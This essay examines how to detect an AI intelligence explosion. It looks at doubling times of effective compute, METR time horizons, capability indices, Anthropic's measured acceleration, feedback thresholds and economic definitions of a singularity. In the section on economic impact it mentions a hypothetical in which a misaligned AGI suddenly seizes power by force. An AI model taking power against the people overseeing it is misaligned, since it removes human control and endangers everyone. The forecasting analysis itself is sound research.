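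| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark results of leading models | About 6 times (1 to 50) | 4.6 months (2.1 months to never) |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach fixed scores, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 3 to 2 months |

To apply the definition, a forecaster would have to notice much smaller differences. Under Forethought's median assumptions, each doubling of software after full automation takes about 97% as long as the one before. If one doubling took 4.6 months, the next would be about four days shorter. If full automation had already cut the doubling time to 11 days, the difference would be eight hours. At this ratio, it would take about 44 doublings for the doubling time to fall from 7.6 months to two.

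A method with a constant bias would still show doubling times shrinking in the right proportion. But the bias is unlikely to stay constant while companies change how they train their models and researchers replace old benchmarks. Switching methods is riskier still, because someone who used the 2024 estimate for the early 2020s and MIRI's for 2025 would see the doubling time fall from 7.6 months to three or less, even if nothing had accelerated.

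Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their ability scale could detect a sudden acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a twofold increase in speed within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation. A gradual change of 3% per doubling would be far harder to detect.

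Effective compute also includes growth in physical computation, which narrows the spread a little. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the training computation of notable models. At that rate, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months if algorithmic gains are three times a year, and every 2.6 months if they are six times a year.

### From computation to tasks

Even a perfect measure of effective compute would not show what AI could do with it. Davidson links effective compute to capability by guessing that AI that can do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much of it as AI that can do 20% of them. He calls this factor the effective FLOP gap.

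The evidence in Davidson's Open Philanthropy summary is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would take about 90,000 times as much computation. Comparisons with brains suggest a smaller number. He roughly extrapolated that a brain ten times as large would add about 120 IQ points, which seemed to him enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need only 10 to 100 times as much training computation.

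The gap between AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them could be wide, because AI can be very good at some tasks long before it is any good at others. But the gap could also be narrow. Businesses may find it so awkward to automate part of a job that they gain little until AI can do almost all of it, in which case AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks might already be close to performing the rest.

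A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the share of tasks rose evenly from 20% to 100% over those doublings, each would add six percentage points. Each doubling would add 24 points with the smallest gap Davidson considers plausible, a factor of ten, and three points with the largest, a factor of 100 million.

In Kwa's METR model, where AI's share of AI R&D approaches but never reaches 100%, the effect of doubling effective compute depends on the parameter v, which he calls the "automation velocity". To raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa considers values from about 4.5 to 67 plausible for this factor. If it is above 37, his central forecast for 99% automation moves to 2036 or later.

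Each time effective compute grows by the same factor, automation increases by less. The table shows four such steps for a fairly fast and a fairly slow automation velocity, with effective compute set to 1 at the halfway point.

| Share of AI R&D automated | Labour speed-up if AI works instantly | Effective compute, 4.5-fold per step | Effective compute, 37-fold per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
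| 73% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 37 |
| 88% | 8.4 | 20 | 1,300 |
| 95% | 21 | 90 | 49,000 |
| 98% | 56 | 400 | 1.8 million |

Reaching 98% takes about nine doublings of effective compute in the fast case and 21 in the slow case. Each of the later steps adds only a few percentage points but more than doubles the speed-up.

Kwa thinks the two key uncertainties in forecasts of this kind are the measurement of algorithmic progress and the link from effective compute to automation. He doubts that anyone could test the model against the past, because AI did so little AI R&D before 2025. He suggests repeating studies of how much AI speeds up researchers, or testing older models on the work that people now give to newer ones.

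The AI Futures Model, which Kwa simplified, relies on time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

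A small difference in this factor adds up over many doublings. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months. If every doubling is equally hard, ten of them take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, ten take 64 months. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor precisely, so he left it out of his own model.

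### Three measures, three kinds of doubling

Time horizons and benchmark scores are easier to observe than effective compute, so a forecaster might prefer to time their doublings instead. The results would not be interchangeable. With the average k of Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, doubling effective compute adds 0.116 to a model's ability. They also compared ability with METR's time horizons and found that, roughly,

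time horizon = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

An increase of 0.116 in ability therefore makes the time horizon about 1.5 times as long. Doubling the time horizon takes roughly three times as much effective compute, or between 2.6 and 4.8 times as much, depending on which Llama generation the value of k comes from.

If this relationship stayed fixed, shorter doubling times for effective compute would also mean shorter ones for the time horizon. But if an AI that can do a week's work needs relatively little improvement to do a month's work, time horizons can double faster and faster while effective compute doubles at a steady pace. Someone who used time horizons to apply the doubling-time definition would then announce a singularity too early.

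Doubling a benchmark index isn't meaningful, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, about 1.7 times as much. Moving the zero point up by one unit would fit the data equally well, but GPT-5's score would then be about 2.8 times GPT-4's.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the equation for ability, a constant doubling time for effective compute produces a steady rise in the index, and if the doubling time shortens, the index rises faster. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a doubling of effective compute every two and a half months. This conversion works only while k stays constant, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could change k as well as b. A steeper rise could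 therefore mean that effective compute is doubling faster, or that each doubling now adds more ability.

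## Are doubling times already shortening?

Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so the best evidence on doubling times comes from time horizons and benchmark indices. Both suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024, and unpublished data from Anthropic suggest that it sped up again in late 2025. But one or two drops in the doubling time don't show that it shrinks with every doubling, and either pattern could have causes other than AI improving AI.

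### Three doubling times from one series

METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Listed in that order, the figures seem to show the doubling time shrinking.

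However, the three periods overlap, and all of them include the models of 2024 and 2025. Suppose a horizon doubles every eight months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that. Its average doubling time up to the end of 2025 is 6.2 months if measured from the start of 2019, 4.8 months from the start of 2023 and 4 months from the start of 2024. These figures also fall from one period to the next, even though the pace changed only once.

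The choice of starting year can also exaggerate the change. If we treat METR's figures as simple averages, the time horizon doubled 8.4 times from 2023 through 2025, and 8.2 of those doublings came in 2024 and 2025, which leaves almost no progress in 2023. A fitted trend isn't a simple average, so this check is rough, but the trend since 2024 may look fast partly because it starts after a slow year.

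Estimates from different months don't fall steadily either. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time for METR's software tasks since 2024 at about four months. METR found a doubling time of 89 days in January 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months that June. METR also found that doubling times varied by type of task, from two to six months across science questions, maths contests and programming.

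One of the time-horizon method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise these measurements are. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had cut the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so the correction would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 from 89 days to about 93 at most.

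Long horizons are a bigger problem. METR measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and estimates its horizon, the task length at which that rate would reach 50%. Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate the 50% point. A 20-hour horizon is then hard to distinguish from a 60-hour one, though they differ by more than one and a half doublings.

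METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. So the measure became uninformative just as AI was doing more of Anthropic's research.

### A steady public index and a faster private one

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 40 benchmarks. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes it as an attempt to represent all of AI progress in one graph. The index rescales the ability scale that Ho and colleagues published in 2025, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to a constant doubling time for effective compute.

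Epoch AI calculated that the leading score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a slope which implies that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. With that slope, the doubling time fell from nearly seven months to about three and a half. The slope from the Llama models would shorten both figures but leave their ratio unchanged.

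That was a large acceleration, but it doesn't seem to have continued. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. In the first half of 2026, Todd considered whether a quick run of strong Anthropic models marked a new acceleration, and concluded that it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

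METR's November report on Anthropic is the strongest evidence that doubling times have already shortened. It uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If an index point still takes as much effective compute as it used to, the doubling time has roughly halved.

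The public index could have missed this because METR also had the scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

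METR also gave reasons why 1.9 might be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. We also can't combine Epoch's acceleration in 2024 with METR's in late 2025 to claim that doubling times have halved twice, because Epoch tracked the best public model from any company, while METR tracked a single company and included models that nobody outside it could use.

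### Acceleration without AI's help

Companies can shorten doubling times without help from AI. They can spend more, buy chips faster or find a new way to train models. Reinforcement learning shows how a new method can cause a temporary acceleration. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation to train a model on text and one unit on reinforcement learning. It can increase the reinforcement learning tenfold twice while its total computation only rises from 101 units to 200. A third tenfold increase would bring the total to 1,100. If reinforcement learning is what makes the models better, they will improve very quickly for a while and then more slowly.

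The doubling-time definition applies only "after full automation", so it excludes accelerations of this kind if they happen while people still do much of the research. But an acceleration after full automation could still have a cause other than feedback from AI, such as investors paying for a sudden increase in chips.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power for training and other outside inputs stopped growing. This can begin before full automation if the feedback is strong enough, and full automation doesn't guarantee it.

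*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar test as a "reproduction number", a term borrowed from epidemiology. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds of development, and below 1 its effects die away. Progress can still be fast below 1, because people and chips may be driving it. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, because the effects can be small at first.

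A graph of past progress therefore can't show how much AI contributed. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, as METR guessed, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. But better data, new methods and more experiments remain possible causes, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

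Code output is weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that its average engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa discussed this rise in the post mentioned earlier. If effortless coding can at most double useful output, as in his reader's example, each finished piece of work must now come with at least four times as much code. Some of the extra code may be useful tests or tools, but an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a much smaller gain in research.

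### How much must each improvement help?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback more directly. With u as the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort) × u × 6.5 > 1

The expression describes one trip around the loop from software to AI's abilities, then to research, and back to software. The ratio in brackets estimates the returns parameter r. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points AI gains when software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

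They assume that software efficiency and research effort each grow threefold a year, so the ratio is 1 and u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by at least that much.

To see whether AI helps this much, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with AI, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough,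 though it appears to be getting stronger.

Their 9% is probably too high. They think staff overestimated their own productivity gains, and research also depends on chips, which don't become more productive when AI helps staff. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour has a similar weight in research as a whole, quadrupling staff productivity raises research effort by only about 60%, or roughly 3% per point. The comparison is also inexact because the fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

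But the 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9%, because it depends on two growth rates that nobody knows well. The table shows what happens if either rate is tenfold a year instead of threefold.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

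The second row uses Ho's best guess for software progress, which puts the threshold below 9%. The third row could be more realistic if companies are rapidly expanding their use of AI in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, past software progress took more effort than the calculation assumes, so each new model has to help more.

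The average since early 2025 could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain from the best internal model at twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If we accept those estimates and ignore the role of chips, a doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. METR's low opinion of these polls is a good reason not to rely on this calculation, but it does show how quickly the answer could change.

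Two of the paper's authors made a similar point in a July note for METR (2026), calling the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that the feedback might weaken if AI agents' progress stalls. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have already worked to optimize. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents' first gains cost less, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so newer agents or a less thoroughly optimized problem might give a different result.

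AI could also run out of useful improvements in one part of training while the rest stays the same. If two necessary processes each use half of the computation and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total computation falls by 45%. Another tenfold improvement in the same process reduces the remaining computation by only 8%. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". An observer who saw only the first improvement could mistake it for the start of a singularity.

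### Naam's doubts and Amodei's claim

Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), six weeks before METR published its findings. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating and noted that AI could automate only short pieces of research at OpenAI. He also expected each improvement in AI to speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration to take exponentially more computing power and money.

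METR's report weakens his first reason, at least for Anthropic. The argument about resources is stronger. Frontier companies have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. If the ECI has risen steadily while these inputs grew exponentially, we don't need feedback from AI to explain the rise, and progress might slow down if the inputs stopped growing. Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

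Dwarkesh Patel replies, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion, that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, AI can check many of its answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. This is a reason to expect much more research labour once AI matches the best researchers, but it doesn't show that AI has reached that point, and automated researchers would still compete for chips.

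Forecasters have sometimes been too cautious about the near term. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well on the way to a tripling, but it covers only one company and relies on a benchmark index, which measures effective compute only indirectly.

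In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the strongest claims on this question, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether he was right depends heavily on what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR found that some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, others require growth faster than exponential, and others require AI to develop its successor without people. If any feedback counts, Amodei's claim is easy to accept, but it would still be true if doubling times never shortened again.

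## Why might the economy not show it?

Faster progress in AI need not make the economy grow faster, at least not soon. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats the two separately, as capability takeoff and impact takeoff. He measures impact takeoff as the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to AI transforming it. In economic terms, he would call an extra $5 trillion of output a year significant and a tenfold increase in the growth rate transformative.

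Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. If AI becomes far more capable within a year, but regulations, safety concerns and other obstacles to using it disappear gradually over several decades, the impact takeoff will be slow. Impact takeoff can also be the faster of the two if companies adopt more advanced AI with less delay. In Davidson's extreme example, regulations prevent nearly all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with ours, suddenly takes power by force, so people watching growth figures would have no warning.

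Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that companies may have to reorganise their work and make other investments before AI raises their productivity. Until then, productivity may stagnate or even fall, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

### How much output does automation add?

Output can also lag behind AI's abilities when companies adopt AI at once. Davidson applies his range for automated research to GDP as well, so automating half of all tasks multiplies GDP by between 2 and 8. If AI takes over a share x of all tasks, the upper end of the range is

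1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 + 1/b)

where b is the strength of the bottleneck from the tasks people still do. Davidson's best guess for b is 0.5, which makes the exponent 3. With b = 1, automating half of all tasks would multiply GDP by at most 4.

These are one-off gains in the level of output. If automating half of all tasks took ten years, GDP would grow by 7% to 23% a year over that decade, and then this source of growth would stop.

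The formula leaves out machines, buildings and other physical capital, which makes the gains look larger than they would be. In his Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson also gives a more direct estimate of the value of automating 20% of cognitive tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for human labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion. This would raise GDP by 10%, which is below the 25% at the lower end of his range.

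Davidson's full model does include capital, and in its limiting case research speeds up far more than output grows. He assumes an unlimited number of AGIs that can do every cognitive task, but no more machines and equipment than before. His "wild guess" is that GDP would rise about sixfold, while hardware research would go about 100 times as fast. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he holds technology fixed as well as capital, he puts the rise in GDP at about fourfold. His example of the bottleneck is a house, which requires physical materials that no amount of thinking can replace.

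The same event could therefore transform chip design but appear in the national accounts only as a long boom. A sixfold rise in GDP over 20 years means growth of about 9% a year, and a fourfold rise means about 7%. Either rate would be far above the world economy's recent growth of about 3%, but well below what most economic definitions of the singularity require.

Davidson's limit holds only while capital and technology stay the same. Research that moved 100 times as fast would improve technology, and a richer economy could build more machines. The bottleneck is therefore a better argument for a delay than for output never catching up.

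### Definitions based on growth

Some writers define the singularity by economic growth. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that smarter people and machines matter because they get things done faster and more efficiently. A forecaster using this definition can track the growth rate of the world economy without deciding what counts as intelligence, and can ignore improvements too local to affect the total.

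The essay draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who looked for sudden jumps in growth in human history. He found that growth sped up about 250-fold with agriculture and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution. He writes that if the next jump is similar, the world economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing 15 years by his two factors gives three weeks to three months.) Two jumps are very little evidence for a pattern, and other patterns fit them equally well. For example, the essay suggests that the jumps shrink by a factor of about four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15, in which case the economy would double about once a year.

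The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Suppose the economy grows by 4% a year, then by 30% in one year and 100% in the next. Output rises by only 46% in the four years before the year in which it doubles, so this takeoff is fast. If growth instead stays at 20% for four years before it reaches 100%, output has already doubled once, so the takeoff counts as slow, though it might not seem slow to the people living through it.

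This test depends on the ratio between successive doubling times. In 2017, Christiano guessed that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. Davidson expects a couple of doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, after which the change would become more gradual. He also gives more than a 20% chance that one doubling will take less than an eighth as long as the previous one.

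Davidson's historical figures show why shorter doubling times aren't enough to define an economic singularity. In his table, the doubling time of world output falls seven times in a row, from 1,055 years in 1100 to 15 years in 1977. It then rises to 23 years in 2000 and falls to 19 in 2019. A forecaster who applied the doubling-time condition to output, without requiring full automation first, would conclude that the singularity began in the Middle Ages and ended in the 1970s.

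Most economic definitions therefore set a minimum growth rate. Davidson measures the speed of takeoff by how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. The five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974, and he expects people to struggle to keep up when growth reaches 20%. He doesn't count growth from recovery after a war or disaster. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) used a threshold of 30% for "explosive growth". *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20%.

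| Threshold | Growth in a year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Davidson's takeoff measure | 5% | 14 years |
| End of Davidson's measure, and Nordhaus's singularity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson's possible next jump | More than 4,000-fold | A week to a month |

An economy that settled at 25% growth would have passed Nordhaus's singularity, but it would never reach Davidson's explosive growth or Christiano's one-year doubling.

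### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, wanted to know how cheap computing could cause such growth and whether there was any sign of it. In his model, the economy has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. Output grows according to

growth of output = a × (growth of capital + improvement in its productivity) + (1 − a) × growth of labour

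where a is capital's share of income. What happens to a depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers can use one input in place of another. If it is below 1, a shrinks towards zero, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. If it is above 1, a rises towards 1. Information capital then produces ever more of the economy's output, including more information capital, and growth accelerates.

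Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years, even though technology improves at the same rate throughout. The economy could therefore have a singularity, in the form of a Type I explosion in output, without any acceleration in research.

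He then compared six predictions of this model with American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is above 1 | It is close to 1, and the data can't settle which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
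| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | It has slowly fallen relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Its share has risen, but it is still far from dominant | Positive |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden productivity gains | They show no broad acceleration | Negative |

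The last test is a response to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus agreed that the statistics underestimated some improvements, such as in mobile phones. But if companies were buying much better technology than the statistics recorded, their own productivity should have risen quickly, and in most industries it hadn't.

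Even the two positive results suggest that the singularity is far away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, it will reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus published the paper in a journal in 2021. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he concluded that 20% growth was at least 100 years away.

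These dates deserve little weight, because extending a straight line is a poor way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate. The tests are more useful as a description of the economy before 2015. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant thought that economic evidence like this, on its own, would make a singularity before 2100 less likely than not. But an objection in the thread was that Nordhaus used a small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions about technological change. His data also couldn't contain much evidence about AI that does research, since hardly any such AI existed.

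The results also depend on which tests are chosen. An earlier draft included tests of capital-goods prices and wage growth. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about that draft, counted four of its six predictions as wrong. In the 2017 version, three results are negative and one is ambiguous.

Nordhaus also examined consumer spending and found another reason rapid progress in one industry might barely affect total growth. An industry's contribution depends on its share of spending. If a service accounts for 1% of spending and its output doubles in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth. If its price then falls so far that it accounts for only 0.1% of spending, another doubling adds a tenth of a point. In American data going back to 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This lowered growth by only about 0.1% a year,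 but the effect could be larger if AI made many services almost free.

More recent growth figures don't look like a singularity either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's economic expectations with what happened and finds no obvious increase in growth. It attributes the two unusually strong years to other causes, 2004 to the start of the housing bubble and 2021 to the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil discussed the puzzle in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. If technology were destroying more jobs than it created, people would be working fewer hours for the same output, and measured productivity should be rising sharply.

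### The case against watching GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, has argued against using GDP to measure takeoff. Davidson mentions Kokotajlo's critique and adds a similar worry, that economic signs may appear only long after someone has developed dangerous AI. Suppose a company automates its research in January and has a far more capable system by December, but lets only its own staff use it. That year's GDP would include the company's new data centres but would not show what the system could do.

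The best defence of GDP is that people can observe it. Davidson calls growth "easily measurable" in his Open Philanthropy summary, but admits that most of his capability metrics aren't straightforward to measure. GDP also tends to rise with military power, technological progress and the total amount a civilization can produce. Davidson expects growth to stay steady or slow without advanced AI or a few other possible breakthroughs, so he thinks it would be reasonable to attribute most of a sudden acceleration to AI if it had no other obvious cause.

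Each argument is right about a different forecast. Growth of 20% a year would be strong evidence that something like an impact takeoff was under way. Growth of 3% is only weak evidence against a capability takeoff, because growth would stay ordinary for a while under nearly every explanation in this section. GDP is therefore a fair measure for resolving forecasts about the economy, but it gives poor warning of a capability takeoff.

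### Would faster research eventually mean explosive growth?

Most models that predict explosive growth rely on more than fast research. Davidson observes that growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, though income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. For most of that history, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology. The link to population broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI might replace that link, because an economy can use its output to build more machines that do people's work.

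In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined how AGI might produce this kind of growth. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment pays for chips, chips let AI automate more tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. A software-only singularity would speed up part of this loop, but the economy would still have to build the chips and everything else that production requires.

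Growiec and Prettner clearly distinguish research from output. They use "technological singularity" for a state in which the economy no longer needs human input, and rule out infinite output as physically impossible. They expect growth to approach the rate at which the world accumulates computing power and robots once people are no longer the bottleneck. For computing power, that rate has historically been 20% to 30% a year. They deliberately don't use the growth rates of frontier training runs or algorithmic efficiency, which have been much higher.

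At 20% to 30% annual growth, output doubles roughly every three years. Some recent estimates put the doubling time of effective compute at about three months. If both rates held after full automation, effective compute would double ten to fifteen times for each doubling of the economy. Even this assumes that energy and other inputs don't run short, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge.

Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which AI automates all work within 20 years, and another in which it does so within five. They found that output could grow about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case, especially in the five-year scenario. But society might choose to reserve some work for people, such as that of judges and priests, even if machines were able to do it.

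Growth and wages could also move in opposite directions. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, because machines can do anything a worker can. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers receive a shrinking share of income, but by year 80 their wages are rising 200% a year, because capital never fully replaces them. A singularity defined as the end of paid work could therefore arrive in the first economy but never in the second, even though growth explodes in both.

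Data, as well as research, could accelerate growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that accumulates both data and capital. Accumulating only one produces finite growth, but each makes the other more valuable, so accumulating both can make output infinite in finite time. If AI use generates the data, the model suggests that explosive growth could depend partly on how widely people use AI.

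Sceptics doubt that the research link is strong enough. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites evidence that the productivity of research across the economy halves about every 13 years. If so, the world has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace. AI could supply that effort, and a hundredfold increase would offset almost seven halvings, which would take nearly 90 years at that rate. The halvings might come much sooner with so much more research, though, because ideas probably get harder to find as people discover more of them, not simply as time passes. The paper also suggests that AI trained on human data might mostly copy what people already do, in which case it would add few new ideas.

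The main question is whether AI lets capital replace human labour throughout the economy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if it does. Automating AI research would replace human labour in only one industry. Better AI might then help engineers design cheap robots and automate other industries, but each of those steps takes time, and a forecast of the doubling time of effective compute doesn't include it.

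### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

Software development is a good place to look for the gap between faster work and greater output, because AI already does much of the work. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 30 million changes to code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It estimated that AI was writing 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States.

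In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what developers gained from such tools. They studied over 100,000 GitHub users and three generations of AI: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of all three generations.

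| Measure of work | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3-fold |

The gain from AI shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer and his co-authors find that a 180% increase in commits, their main measure of coding activity, comes with only 30% more releases. They attribute this to the people who still have to review changes and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI speeds up and the human effort that follows, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

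Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity of 0.25 implies a much tighter bottleneck than Davidson's best guess. It corresponds to b = 3 in his formula, where he uses b = 0.5. Automating half of all tasks would then multiply output by at most 2.5, compared with 8 under his assumption, and automating three-quarters would multiply it by at most 6.3 instead of 64. This comparison is only illustrative, because Demirer and colleagues studied successive stages of one kind of work and warn that their figures may not apply to other fields.

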